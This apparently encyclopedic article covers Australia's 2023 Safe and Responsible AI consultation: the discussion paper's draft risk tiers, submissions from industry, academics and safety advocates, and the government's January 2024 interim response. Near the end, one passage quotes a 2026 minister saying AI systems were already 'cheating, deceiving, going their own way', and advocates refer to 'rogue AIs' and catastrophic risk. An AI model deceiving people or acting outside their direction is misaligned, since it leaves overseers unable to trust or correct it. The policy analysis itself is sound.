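# Australia's 2023 Safe and Responsible AI consultation and the government's January 2024 interim response

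## The June 2023 discussion paper and its draft risk tiers

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the discussion paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* on 1 June 2023 and ran the public consultation that followed. It asked whether Australia's laws and voluntary codes could deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and, if not, what the government should add. The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. The most concrete part of the paper was a draft scheme that sorted uses of AI into three levels of risk, with heavier duties at higher levels. The department presented the scheme as a possible draft and did not commit the government to it.

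### Background

Australia had no AI statute in mid-2023. It relied on technology-neutral laws, which apply whatever tools a business uses, and on rules for particular industries. *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), a two-part digest of the discussion paper for the law firm MinterEllison, explains that, for example, the Privacy Act 1988 governs personal information used to build AI systems, the Australian Consumer Law covers AI in consumer products, and the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 covers AI that works as a medical device. The department's own list also included copyright, competition, discrimination, online safety, administrative and criminal law (Gizmodo Australia, *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)*, 2023). Privacy law had already been applied to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that breached it by scraping people's biometric data from the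 internet without telling them.

Australia also had a voluntary code, the AI Ethics Framework, which the federal government introduced on 7 November 2019. Its eight principles carried no penalties. Sydney Informatics Hub's *ChatRegs23* reproduces them: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability (a person can challenge what an AI system did to them) and accountability. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in *Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that it had tested the principles with large businesses, including the Commonwealth Bank, Microsoft and Telstra.

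The 2023 consultation followed an earlier attempt in March 2022, when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under the previous government, consulted on regulating AI and automated decision-making. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), the department never published its planned discussion paper on possible reforms.

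OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the department cited the chatbot's impact when explaining why it was consulting again. Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science since June 2022, opened the consultation with a media release titled *Safe and responsible AI*. In it, he announced both the discussion paper and a rapid report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt) from the National Science and Technology Council, a government advisory body.

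Husic had commissioned the rapid report, and the council had delivered it in March. It drew on 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers, according to ADM+S, a research centre whose members were among them. King & Wood Mallesons, in *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, summarised the three groups into which the council sorted the risks. Technical risks include weak security and outputs that nobody can explain. Contextual and social risks arise when people use AI in high-stakes settings such as policing, health and social services. Systemic risks include harm to democracy and the dominance of a few transnational suppliers. iTnews, in *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, quoted the council as saying it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade".

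The government had an economic motive as well as a protective one. According to Mellis and Thomas, the department reasoned that Australians' low trust in AI had kept adoption low, and that better rules might raise both. In his release, Husic called for safeguards and also cited the $41 million in the latest budget for the responsible development of AI.

### What the paper covered

The paper runs to 42 pages. In it, the department defined AI as an engineered system that makes predictions, gives advice, takes decisions or produces content, and that works towards goals people set but "without explicit programming" (quoted in Jacobson, *AI Regulation in Australia Discussion Paper*). Cornwalls noted in *Mind the Gap* (2023) that the department also counted simple rules-based algorithms as AI techniques, alongside neural networks, and included automated decision-making even where no AI is involved.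 A rules-based algorithm is explicit programming, more or less by definition, so its inclusion is hard to reconcile with the department's definition. The first consultation question invited people to propose better definitions.

The paper's statement of scope, reproduced by the policy library APO (2023), excludes the effects of AI on the labour market and skills, national security, intellectual property and specifically military uses, but includes AI with both military and civilian uses. The department was looking for gaps and ways to fill them, and did not attempt a full analysis of every law that might apply to AI.

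*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* set two aims for any new measure: to ensure appropriate safeguards, especially for high-risk uses of AI and automated decisions, and to give businesses enough certainty to invest. Australia is, in the department's words, a "relatively small, open economy". It buys AI systems from suppliers who build for the world market, and could lose access to them if its rules differed too much from those of its trading partners. The department therefore surveyed other governments and found that their approaches varied. Singapore preferred voluntary measures, the United States had so far relied on them, the European Union and Canada were writing AI laws, and the United Kingdom had issued principles for its existing regulators to apply.

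The second part of Mellis and Thomas's digest covers fourteen kinds of measure that the department set out on a scale from voluntary to regulatory. The voluntary measures include public education and codes of conduct that an industry writes for itself. New legislation and outright bans are at the regulatory end. Many of the measures can be either voluntary or compulsory. A technical standard, for example, is voluntary until a statute makes it compulsory. In co-regulation, an industry drafts its own code and Parliament sets the penalties. The department also listed regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings where firms may experiment), advisory bodies, closer cooperation between regulators, testing and certification, and notices telling people that an AI system is in use. The list also included a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do, though this could also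 serve as the method for deciding when to apply the other measures.

The department then put 20 questions to the public under six headings.

| Heading | Questions | What the department asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 1 | Whether its definitions were right |
| Potential gaps in approaches | 2–4 | Risks that existing regulation misses; non-regulatory initiatives; coordination across government |
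| Responses suitable for Australia | 5 | Foreign measures worth adapting |
| Target areas | 6–11 | Public and private sector use; government's own practice; generic or technology-specific solutions; transparency; bans; public trust |
| Implications and infrastructure | 12–13 | Effects of bans on the tech sector and trade; changes needed for testing and assurance |
| Risk-based approaches | 14–20 | Support for the approach and its limits; the draft elements; overlap with existing assessments; general-purpose models; voluntary or mandatory status |

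Seven of the 20 questions concern the risk-based approach. In *Calculated risk* (2023), the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth took that number and the international climate as signs that Australia would probably adopt one. That was a reasonable guess, but in question 20 the department was still asking whether the approach should be voluntary or legally required, whether it should apply to public bodies, private ones or both, and whether it should apply to developers (who build AI systems), deployers (who use them) or both.

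Sources give two closing dates for the consultation because the department extended the original eight-week deadline of 26 July 2023 to 4 August. Law firm digests from June and early July give the first date, and APO's entry still does. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* dates the consultation from 1 June to 4 August.

### How the draft tiers worked

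According to King & Wood Mallesons, the department gave three arguments for a risk-based approach. Such an approach lets requirements depend on the context in which AI is used, spares low-risk uses from heavy obligations, and still allows AI in high-risk settings where the risks and costs are justified and can be explained.

Under the draft, an organisation would first judge what harm its proposed use of AI could do. The nature of that harm would determine the risk tier, and the tier would determine the organisation's duties. The table below combines summaries by King & Wood Mallesons, Mellis and Thomas, and a third law firm, Sidley, in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

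| Tier | Impact | Examples in the paper | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters; chess programs; chatbots that direct consumers to service options | Basic self-assessment; general explanation; user training; internal monitoring and documentation |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | First assessment of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness; chatbots for emergency services; hiring and evaluating employees | Comprehensive self-assessment; plain-language notices; meaningful points of human involvement; recurring training; frequent monitoring and documentation |
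| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots; real-time decisions in self-driving cars | Impact assessment with peer review by external experts; published explanations; external audits |

The paper's Attachment C set out the duties as draft elements, each with stricter standards at higher risk tiers. The first element was an impact assessment. A low-risk deployer would complete a basic self-assessment, a medium-risk deployer would write a comprehensive one, and a high-risk deployer would have to submit its assessment to outside experts. Notices would tell people when an organisation uses AI in ways that may materially affect them. Corrs Chambers Westgarth observed that much would depend on how the government defined "use of AI" and "materially affect", since other countries disagree on whether a duty to notify requires a decision to be wholly automated or only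 substantially so.

"Human in the loop" means that a person can step in, or has to sign off, before the system's output takes effect. The need for it would depend on the complexity and risk of the decision. The department acknowledged that human review may be too burdensome where a system makes very large numbers of decisions, which are often the decisions organisations automate to save labour. Corrs Chambers Westgarth could not see how this problem would be resolved.

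Explanations might go to the people affected, experts or regulators, and would range from a general account at the low tier to published explanations of the system at the high tier. The firm also doubted whether a true explanation of a machine-learning system's decision is technically possible. Training would start with the system's users and recur at the medium tier, and an organisation might also have to name employees responsible for oversight. Monitoring and documentation would be internal at the low tier and subject to external audit at the high tier.

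Moving from the low tier to the medium tier requires an organisation to do more of the same work, more carefully, but it still assesses itself. The high tier adds outside scrutiny through the peer review and the audit. The line between medium and high would therefore make the most difference to an organisation's costs and exposure, and it also takes the most judgement to draw.

### A hiring tool in the draft tiers and on the EU's list

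Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and its recruiters interview only the people near the top. The retailer first has to consider what harm a mistake would do. If the software wrongly ranks an applicant low, that person loses the chance of a job, probably without learning why. The loss is ongoing, and it is hard to undo once the retailer has hired someone else. This harm fits the medium tier, where the department placed AI for hiring and evaluating employees.

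The retailer would then write a comprehensive self-assessment, tell applicants in plain language that it uses AI, and give recruiters real opportunities to overrule the ranking. It would also have to train its staff and check the tool frequently, two duties that the National Law Review's *Australian Government Contemplates Asimov's Omnibus* (2023) singled out for hiring. It would not need an external audit of the software.

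If the vendor sells the same product to forty large employers, and it marks down anyone with a gap in their work history, each employer would still rate it medium-risk based on its own vacancies. Across the labour market, however, the same people would lose out repeatedly. That looks like a systemic impact, which belongs in the high tier. The draft wording doesn't specify whether to count the harm employer by employer or in total. An organisation that classifies its own system has an incentive to count it employer by employer, because that gives a lower risk rating.

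The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in June 2023, took that judgement away from the employer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out that the draft named a CV-scanning tool that ranks applicants as a high-risk application, so specific legal requirements would apply to it. *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, a Chambers and Partners article on a later stage of the Australian reform, described this as a list-based method, in which the law identifies domains such as employment or law enforcement and describes the high-risk systems within each. Under the alternative, a principles-based method, organisations assess for themselves how severe and extensive the harm could be. Australia's draft tiers of 2023 were principles-based, with examples to guide the assessment.

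With a list, an employer can know how a product is classified before buying it. But someone must keep the list current, and a harmless product can end up in the same category as a dangerous one because both concern hiring. Principles can cover a use that nobody thought to list, but two employers applying them may classify the same software differently.

The two regimes differed less than their labels suggest. The draft AI Act left most systems outside its banned and high-risk categories largely unregulated, while Australia's medium tier came with a full set of duties. The larger difference was that the EU's requirements would be law, while Australia's might be voluntary. The discussion paper rated AI used in hiring as medium risk, but a parliamentary committee later wanted all employment-related AI, from recruitment to termination, classed as high-risk, as iTnews reported in *HR uses of AI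 may be classified "high-risk" in Australia*.

### Where the definitions strain

The three definitions do not cover every case because they combine how bad a harm is with how long it lasts, and a serious harm can be brief. For example, a fraud filter might wrongly freeze a tenant's bank account on the day the rent is due. The harm is serious, not "minor", so the use does not fit the low tier. But the bank can lift the freeze the next morning, so the harm is neither ongoing nor difficult to reverse, and the use does not fit the medium tier either. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) raised another problem with a single scale in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission from the nonprofit Gradient Institute, objecting that risk is not one-dimensional.

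A chatbot's risk level depends on its context. The paper rates a chatbot that directs shoppers to the right service desk as low risk, and one that directs citizens to emergency services as medium risk. In Sidley's view, a chatbot in a medical setting could be high risk if it follows "existing processes" that already discriminate against vulnerable people. The paper's low-risk example seems to cover such a chatbot, which does the same kind of job as the shop's. An organisation can manage this if it knows what its chatbot is for.

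The draft tiers classify AI by use, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know how it will be used. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, may end up drafting advertisements in one company and screening patients in another. If the developer had to classify the model by its most dangerous possible use, nearly every such model would be high risk. Leaving classification to the deployer would put the duty on a business that may never have seen the training data and cannot change the model. The department left the problem to question 19, where it asked how a risk-based approach "might" apply to such systems. Corrs Chambers Westgarth warned that many products run on the same underlying model, so separate obligations for each could duplicate or contradict one another. The Australian draft had no separate layer for foundation models, whereas the European Parliament's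 negotiators were by then adding one to the AI Act, with duties to assess and reduce risks and to register in an EU database.

Australia's draft scheme also had no prohibited tier and stopped at high risk. The EU's draft had four levels of risk (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable) and banned uses at the fourth, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Electronic Frontiers Australia criticised the omission in *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023). Bans appeared elsewhere in the paper, as one of the fourteen kinds of measure and in two of the questions. In question 10 the department asked whether Australia should ban any high-risk applications completely, and by what criteria. In question 12 it asked how banning activities such as social scoring, or facial recognition in some circumstances, would affect the country's tech sector and trade.

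## What industry, academics and safety advocates told the government

The department received more than 500 submissions on the discussion paper. Almost all submitters called on the government to prevent or respond to the harms of AI. They disagreed about whether Australia needed new laws or only improvements to its existing ones, whether the draft risk tiers would work, and how seriously to take the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe.

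### Who took part

By November 2023 the department had published 448 of the submissions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Town hall meetings drew another 345 people, and roundtables more than 200. The Australian Government said about 20% of submissions, or roughly 100, came from people writing in a personal capacity, who were the largest group. The rest came from companies and industry bodies, universities, advocacy groups, law firms, health and care organisations and government agencies.

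Respondents chose to take part because they had a stake in the outcome, relevant expertise or a strong opinion, so their submissions cannot show what share of Australians held any given view. A tally for or against a proposal would partly measure how well each side had organised. The submissions are most useful as a collection of arguments, since a bank's lawyers or a machine-learning researcher will find faults in a draft that most people would miss. They also show where organised interests stood.

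The advocacy group Good Ancestors Policy ran workshops across Australia and online to help people worried about AI write submissions. In July 2023 the organisers reported that about 50 people had attended so far. About three-quarters expected to make a submission, and about 70% said they probably would not have done so without the workshop. If everyone who expected to submit did so, the workshops added between 20 and 35 submissions, a noticeable number compared with the 100 or so from individuals.

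The government headed part of its summary "Australians want more to be done", but described the balance of opinion with words like "many" and "some" rather than counts. The heading may well be right. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a survey in which 74% of respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. But respondents had to pick one of the two worries, and a 2026 survey is weak evidence about opinion in 2023.

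### New laws or old ones

According to the government, industry groups generally wanted it to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act, like those that the European Union, Canada and Korea were pursuing, but adapted to Australia. Individual submissions mostly match this account.

National Australia Bank (NAB), one of the country's largest banks, wanted to build on existing legislation. According to HSF Kramer's summary, NAB argued that privacy law and financial services regulation could already address emerging AI risks in their own fields. Because amending laws takes time, it asked the government to explain in the meantime how current laws apply to AI. It would accept AI-specific rules where existing law missed a material risk, but only if they were narrow enough to close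 that gap without duplicating other rules or hindering innovation.

A bank has good reason to take this position because it already answers to several regulators, and a general AI Act could add another set of duties to the same loan decision. Existing law had also been applied to algorithms. The Guardian's *Australian government considers ban on ‘high-risk’ uses of AI such as deepfakes* (2023) gave the example of Trivago, a hotel booking website that paid penalties because its algorithm misled customers into thinking they were seeing the cheapest rates.

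But Trivago paid only after it had misled people, and the academics wanted rules that would apply earlier. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), writing for the research centre ADM+S, called for ex-ante regulation in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*. This would require firms to look for risks during design and development, before a system affects anyone. The University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics also wanted such rules and pressed for long-overdue privacy reforms.

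Weatherall and colleagues also objected to relying on existing law because some harms from AI have no legal remedy in Australia, although similar countries provide one. Where a remedy exists, the person harmed often has to go through mediation or an overworked regulator. They wanted unions and advocacy groups to have more ways to bring cases, better access to evidence, and clearer rules on who must prove what when several companies have contributed to a system.

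On the day the consultation opened, Husic cited Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, as something he did not want repeated (*Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*). The scheme ran for years even though it was unlawful under the laws of the time. Stopping it sooner would have required a check before it started or a quick way to challenge it afterwards, not just a change in the law.

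Robodebt is also a warning for anyone drafting an AI Act, because it used simple income averaging and no machine learning, so a narrow definition of AI could miss a similar scheme. A consumer law against misleading conduct does not need to define AI, but the reach of an AI Act depends on its definition, and the submissions disagreed about what that should be. Canva, an Australian design software company, wanted definitions that matched those used globally, with generative AI treated separately because it is less predictable. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, wanted the definition to focus on what is unique about the technology. Microsoft asked for a more specific definition of foundation models, arguing that they are a narrow class and do not go directly to users. Weatherall and colleagues called the department's definition of machine learning circular and inaccurate,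 and expected its definitions to become outdated quickly. They generally preferred to regulate activities, decisions and outcomes.

The two camps overlapped more than the government's summary suggests. The Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted the government to improve existing regulation and add risk-based, AI-specific rules. Atlassian, a software company, favoured a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Gradient Institute agreed with most of industry on everyday applications of AI, recommending that regulators apply and explain their existing general and sector-specific rules, and update them where AI created new risks. HSF Kramer also found support across its sample for both better existing laws and targeted new ones. In practice, the camps disagreed over how much new law to add, and whether to wait until the limits of existing law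 were clear.

According to the government, submissions broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient for AI systems capable of causing harm. Many still thought non-regulatory measures could help. CSIRO, the national science agency, proposed seven, including ways to measure trustworthiness and a national sandbox for trying out responsible AI practices.

The minister, Husic, had decided against self-regulation for high-risk uses before all the submissions were in, so they supported his position but cannot have been its origin. The day before the consultation closed, he said in *Interview with Hamish MacDonald, Breakfast, ABC Radio National* that "the era of self regulation is over" for high-risk uses that concerned people.

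### Whether the risk tiers would work

A risk-based approach had wide support, including from Google, AWS and OpenAI. The government overstated this support by calling it a consensus, because its summary also lists the objection that sorting AI by risk is "reductive and ineffective". Supporters argued that risk tiers could give businesses certainty about their obligations and avoid burdening those that did not build or use high-risk AI. Many named uses that they thought should face no extra rules, such as screening parcels.

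Google and the Human Technology Institute wanted regulators to weigh both the severity of a harm and its likelihood. The department's draft defined its tiers by impact alone, so this would have been a considerable change. Under the draft wording, a surgical robot that injures one patient in a hundred sits in the same tier as one that injures one in a million. Adding likelihood would separate them, but a new system has little record from which to estimate it. Repeating risk assessments over time would help with this problem, and HSF Kramer's submission recommended doing so because nobody can foresee every outcome.

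ADM+S gave the approach "qualified support". Weatherall and colleagues thought it could prevent harm at the design stage, encourage better design and keep developers monitoring their systems after release. But they argued that a duty to identify and reduce risks must be backed by a law that makes a company liable if it skips this work and someone suffers harm, and by a realistic chance that somebody will enforce that law. In their view, tiers depend on the legal reforms discussed above and so cannot replace them.

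They also asked who would decide which tier a system belongs in. The developer or deployer usually knows the system best, but also saves money if it is rated low risk. Weatherall and colleagues suggested that the government require organisations to publish at least some of their assessments, so that outsiders could challenge them. They also suggested that the government assign default tiers and let organisations argue for a lower one.

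A default tier counters this incentive better than publishing the assessments does. If software that ranks job applicants starts in the high tier, its vendor must produce evidence to get lighter duties, and faces the stricter rules if it does nothing. With self-assessment alone, a vendor loses little by doing nothing. The drawback is that a set of defaults is close to the EU's list-based method and needs the same upkeep. Publication would take less government work, but it works only if researchers, unions or journalists have the time and expertise to read the assessments.

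Default tiers would not fix faulty tier definitions. Weatherall and colleagues doubted that three categories were enough, and they also noted that the definitions mishandle harms that are brief but severe. They gave the example of a welfare payment that the agency restores after the recipient has missed the rent and become homeless. Anyone classifying a system would have to consider what happens to the person after the error as well as whether the agency can correct it.

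Submissions also disagreed about human oversight. Google emphasised notices and a human in the loop for high-risk uses. Weatherall and colleagues argued that adding a person can worsen a system's problems or hide them. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may catch few errors, while the organisation can still cite the reviewer as proof of care. Weatherall and colleagues also noted that the department's draft requirements did not mention data quality, although poor data can undermine a system before any reviewer sees its output.

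Gradient Institute rejected the draft approach outright, arguing that it would manage risks badly because it would not aim controls at the particular risks of each application. For example, the department had placed both hiring software and emergency-service chatbots in the medium tier. Hiring software needs tests for discrimination between groups of applicants, while the chatbot has to recognise an emergency and keep working when thousands of people use it at once. Notices, staff training and frequent monitoring might help with both, but neither organisation could work out what to test from the tier alone.

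Supporters of risk tiers can reply that a tier need only determine how much scrutiny a system gets, while a regulator or technical standard determines what the scrutiny should cover. CSIRO took a similar position, suggesting that approaches based on rights, quality, principles and outcomes could complement the risk-based one, which it thought was good at dealing with unexpected events. Gradient Institute preferred to work through existing regulators, but that works best where a strong regulator exists. Medical devices have one that can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but no equivalent body checks a retailer's hiring software before use. These arguments support using risk tiers to set priorities, but they don't justify the draft as written, because the department had attached much the same list of duties to every application in a tier.

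### Catastrophic risk and frontier models

Good Ancestors Policy read the government's papers and feared that it was disregarding catastrophic and existential risks in pursuit of economic benefit. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. The group's submission made five requests of the government:

- acknowledge that AI could pose such risks
- manage present harms such as algorithmic bias, worse versions of them such as personalised scams, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs"
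- lead and join international agreements on the full range of AI risks
- fund safety research, improve expertise in government and set up an Australian lab to assess and build safe models
- hold people legally accountable for harms that AI causes

The last request is close to what ADM+S wanted, although the two organisations started from different worries.

In July 2023 a group called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to Husic, signed by AI experts and organisations. The signatories asked the government to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside known risks despite their uncertainty, work with other countries on governance, and support research into AI safety. Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors Policy, was also a spokesperson for the letter, so the letter, the workshops and the group's submission were part of one campaign, but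 the signatories brought their own expertise. Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, called for rules requiring AI labs to be transparent and for tools to analyse advanced systems before release. Both measures would also help with the everyday harms the department had listed.

In its media release for the letter, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Australians for AI Safety accused Husic of ignoring the possibility of catastrophe and dismissing it as "darkly negative". The group did not say when or where he had used those words. Mulheron (2023) repeated them in a report for the radio programme The Wire on 21 July. The quotation therefore depends on the advocates' account, and without the rest of the sentence it is hard to know whether Husic was calling the risk implausible or complaining about the tone of the debate.

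Husic's interviews from the period are a better guide to his views. On 1 June, David Koch opened an interview by reading him a statement in which leading AI experts called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority. Husic answered by citing the public's concern that technology was "getting ahead of itself", and later mentioned Robodebt, but he did not mention extinction. Later that month, after meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he told Kirsten Aiken on ABC's *The Business* that he had tried to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise", and called disinformation "a big threat".

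In November 2023 Husic signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international agreement that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, he still said he did not think the worry was "that the robots will take over", and named AI-generated misinformation as the likelier problem. The advocates were right that he gave catastrophic risk little weight, though their July charge that he ignored it became harder to sustain once he had signed the declaration.

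Ministers later spoke differently about AI. In July 2026 Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said AI systems were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) welcomed the change but wanted more ambition.

The advocates had also complained about the discussion paper. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, objected that the government could publish 42 pages on AI "without mentioning the main thing people are talking about". The Guardian's account of the paper on the day of its release is consistent with her complaint. It reported deepfakes, misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and algorithmic bias, which are serious harms but not threats to humanity. The department had also excluded national security from the paper's scope, which arguably excluded dangers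 such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon.

Gradient Institute also said in its submission that the proposed approach neither acknowledged nor addressed the new risks to public safety from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A catastrophe would qualify for the department's high-risk tier, but external audits of a particular use would do little about a model that was dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it.

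How much the omission mattered depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but wanted "common-sense mitigations just in case". Even a small probability can justify some expense when the harm would be enormous. The University of Queensland cited expert forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Those forecasters earned their reputations in tournaments on questions that could be resolved within a reasonable time, so their skill may not carry over to a question about 2100. The counterargument is that a regulator has limited staff and can act more effectively on harms it can already describe. This supports continued work on bias and scams, but it is a weak argument against research or international cooperation, which made up half of the letter's requests.

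Gradient Institute argued for regulating frontier models on grounds that did not depend on the risk of extinction. It recommended that Australia invest in safety standards and ways to check compliance, promote international agreements to apply them, and then implement them at home. It also proposed a new government body with technical expertise to help existing regulators, write rules for frontier model development and perhaps enforce them. This is consistent with the institute's preference for existing law in other areas, because while a bank regulator can judge a lending tool, no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before someone puts it to use.

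For the most powerful models, OpenAI also encouraged voluntary commitments while governments worked out their rules, and recommended registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models. Licensing was one of the stricter proposals in the consultation because it would let a government block a dangerous model before its release. But it would not apply to OpenAI's current products, and a costly licence could keep out smaller competitors. When Aiken asked Husic how he weighed Altman's self-interest against Altman's calls for regulation, Husic called it "a very valid point" and said the government would make its own decision.

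Weatherall and colleagues shared the National Science and Technology Council's concern about dominant foreign suppliers. They feared that foundation models would concentrate power over knowledge, and wanted Australian researchers to have guaranteed access to the models. Husic had raised access with Altman, who agreed that Australian scientists could engage with OpenAI to understand its models, particularly before new releases. A licence would give Australia firmer control over what companies sold or deployed there, but it could not stop them from training models overseas, so even the strictest domestic scheme would need the international agreements sought by Gradient Institute and the safety advocates.

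## What the January 2024 interim response decided

In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the government concluded that Australia's existing laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI, and it adopted a risk-based approach. It undertook to consider and consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, but did not decide to regulate. Meanwhile, it began work on a voluntary standard, labelling and an expert group. Several law firms and journalists reported a firmer decision, partly because Ed Husic's statements were firmer than his government's written response.

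### The government's reasoning

The Australian Government wanted low-risk uses of AI to "flourish largely unimpeded". Many applications, such as monitoring biodiversity or automating a company's internal processes, pose no risk that calls for regulation.

The government also found that existing laws do not adequately prevent AI from causing harm, and that the legal response after a harm needed work. In the opening summary, it wrote that existing laws "likely do not" prevent such harms, but it dropped "likely" in its later list of conclusions. Submitters had named at least ten areas of law that might need updating or clarifying. For example, it was unclear whether consumer law makes someone who creates a deepfake liable for misleading conduct. The government reported such examples but did not examine each statute individually.

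AI lets organisations make decisions and take actions faster and in greater numbers than before. In the government's view, this makes harms worse and sometimes irreversible. Laws that apply only after harm has occurred are inadequate when compensation cannot repair the damage. A court can order a lender to repay a customer it overcharged, for example, but it cannot undo a death caused by a driverless car.

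The government therefore concluded that it should consider mandatory duties for organisations that develop or use AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings". The word "legitimate" limits the proposal to lawful uses, such as those by hospitals or employers, and excludes uses such as scams.

Irreversible harm is a good reason to check AI systems before release, but it does not show that Australia needs new checks where a regulator already carries out its own, as with medical devices. The government allowed for this by promising to build on existing requirements in any high-risk setting that already had mandatory guardrails.

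### Principles and possible duties

The government set five principles to guide the work: matching obligations to the level of risk, avoiding unnecessary or disproportionate burdens, working openly with experts and the public, supporting international action on AI, and putting people and communities first. It then listed duties that guardrails "could" include.

| Area | Possible duties |
|---|---|
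| Testing | Internal and external tests before and after release; continuing audits and performance monitoring; cyber security and reporting of vulnerabilities; sharing good safety practice |
| Transparency | Telling users when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content; public reports on a system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses; public reports on training data |
| Accountability | Designated roles with responsibility for AI safety; training for developers and deployers in certain settings |

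Husic, in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, his media release for the response, added "possible forms of certification".

Unlike the 2023 draft elements, the list includes reporting on training data, which partly addresses the ADM+S complaint that the department had ignored data quality. It omits human involvement in decisions, which was prominent in the draft, although the government recorded that submitters had asked for it. Submitters had also proposed licensing for high-risk development and bans on uses such as social scoring. The government neither adopted nor rejected these proposals.

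The interim response replaced the three draft tiers with a simpler division between high-risk and low-risk AI. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024), the government suggested that "high risk" would at least cover AI that predicts whether a person will reoffend or is suited to a job, and AI that lets a vehicle drive itself. The discussion paper had classed hiring software as medium risk, so a retailer using it would have assessed itself, but under the interim response the same software could face independent testing.

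The government had not settled on a definition of high-risk AI. The interim response set out the government's own 2023 wording, which referred to "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts, alongside the EU's list of high-risk uses and Canada's proposed principles.

### What the government began, deferred and left to others

The commitments fall into three groups.

| Status in January 2024 | Commitment | Next step |
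|---|---|---|
| Begun at once | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | National AI Centre to develop it with industry |
| Begun at once | Voluntary labelling and watermarking | Department to examine the merits with industry |
| Begun at once | Temporary expert group | Department to set it up to help develop options for guardrails |
| For consultation | Mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings | Consult on the case for them and their form |
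| For consultation | Definition of "high risk" | Develop one for Australia |
| For consultation | Legal vehicle | Choose between amending existing laws and writing a new one |
| Left to other processes | Privacy | Continue the existing law reforms |
| Left to other processes | Online safety | Independent review of the Online Safety Act 2021 |
| Left to other processes | Misinformation | New powers for the communications regulator |
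| Left to other processes | Copyright | Research and consultation by the Attorney-General's Department and IP Australia |

The government's most definite promise was the AI Safety Standard. Businesses had said that they struggled to navigate the many sets of AI principles and needed practical steps. The National AI Centre would combine existing frameworks into a single voluntary guide for companies.

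The government made a weaker commitment on watermarking, which marks content so that people or software can recognise it as AI-made. It formally undertook to start work with industry "on the merits of" voluntary schemes, and only for material in high-risk settings. In *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said that the government would "look to introduce" such schemes, which implies that their merits are settled.

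Husic (2024) named the expert group's twelve members in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, and they first met on 2 February. Submitters had wanted a permanent body, which the government said it might consider in future.

The third group was the broadest and also included rules for automated vehicles, competition law for digital platforms and a framework for generative AI in schools. Some of this work could significantly affect AI. In the privacy reforms, for example, the government agreed in principle to make private organisations assess activities with high privacy risks, as government bodies already had to. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Government announces mandatory regulation for high risk AI* (2024) notes that the government gave little detail on how these reviews were progressing, and that the expert group's remit did not expressly include updating existing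 laws. This omission is odd because amending those laws was one of the two routes to mandatory guardrails.

### "What" safeguards, or "whether" to have them

The government described its central commitment in two ways. In the opening summary of the interim response, it said its immediate focus was on "considering what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", which assumes that some are. Later, after setting out its conclusions, it referred to "considering whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate" and said it would work out how to implement them "if they are".

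The formal action supports the weaker reading. It committed the government to "consider and consult on the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, so the government could have consulted, decided against them and still kept its promise. In a July 2025 entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, Australia's official contact wrote that the government had outlined further work on options "rather than move immediately to legislative approaches". The entry may reflect some hindsight, but it fits the 2024 text.

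Much of the coverage was less careful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer used "mandatory regulation" in its title but then said that the government would consult on the case for a new framework. DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, wrote of the government's "intention to implement a suite of mandatory safeguards". King & Wood Mallesons concluded that the government would "seek to regulate" high-risk AI and that only the method was undecided.

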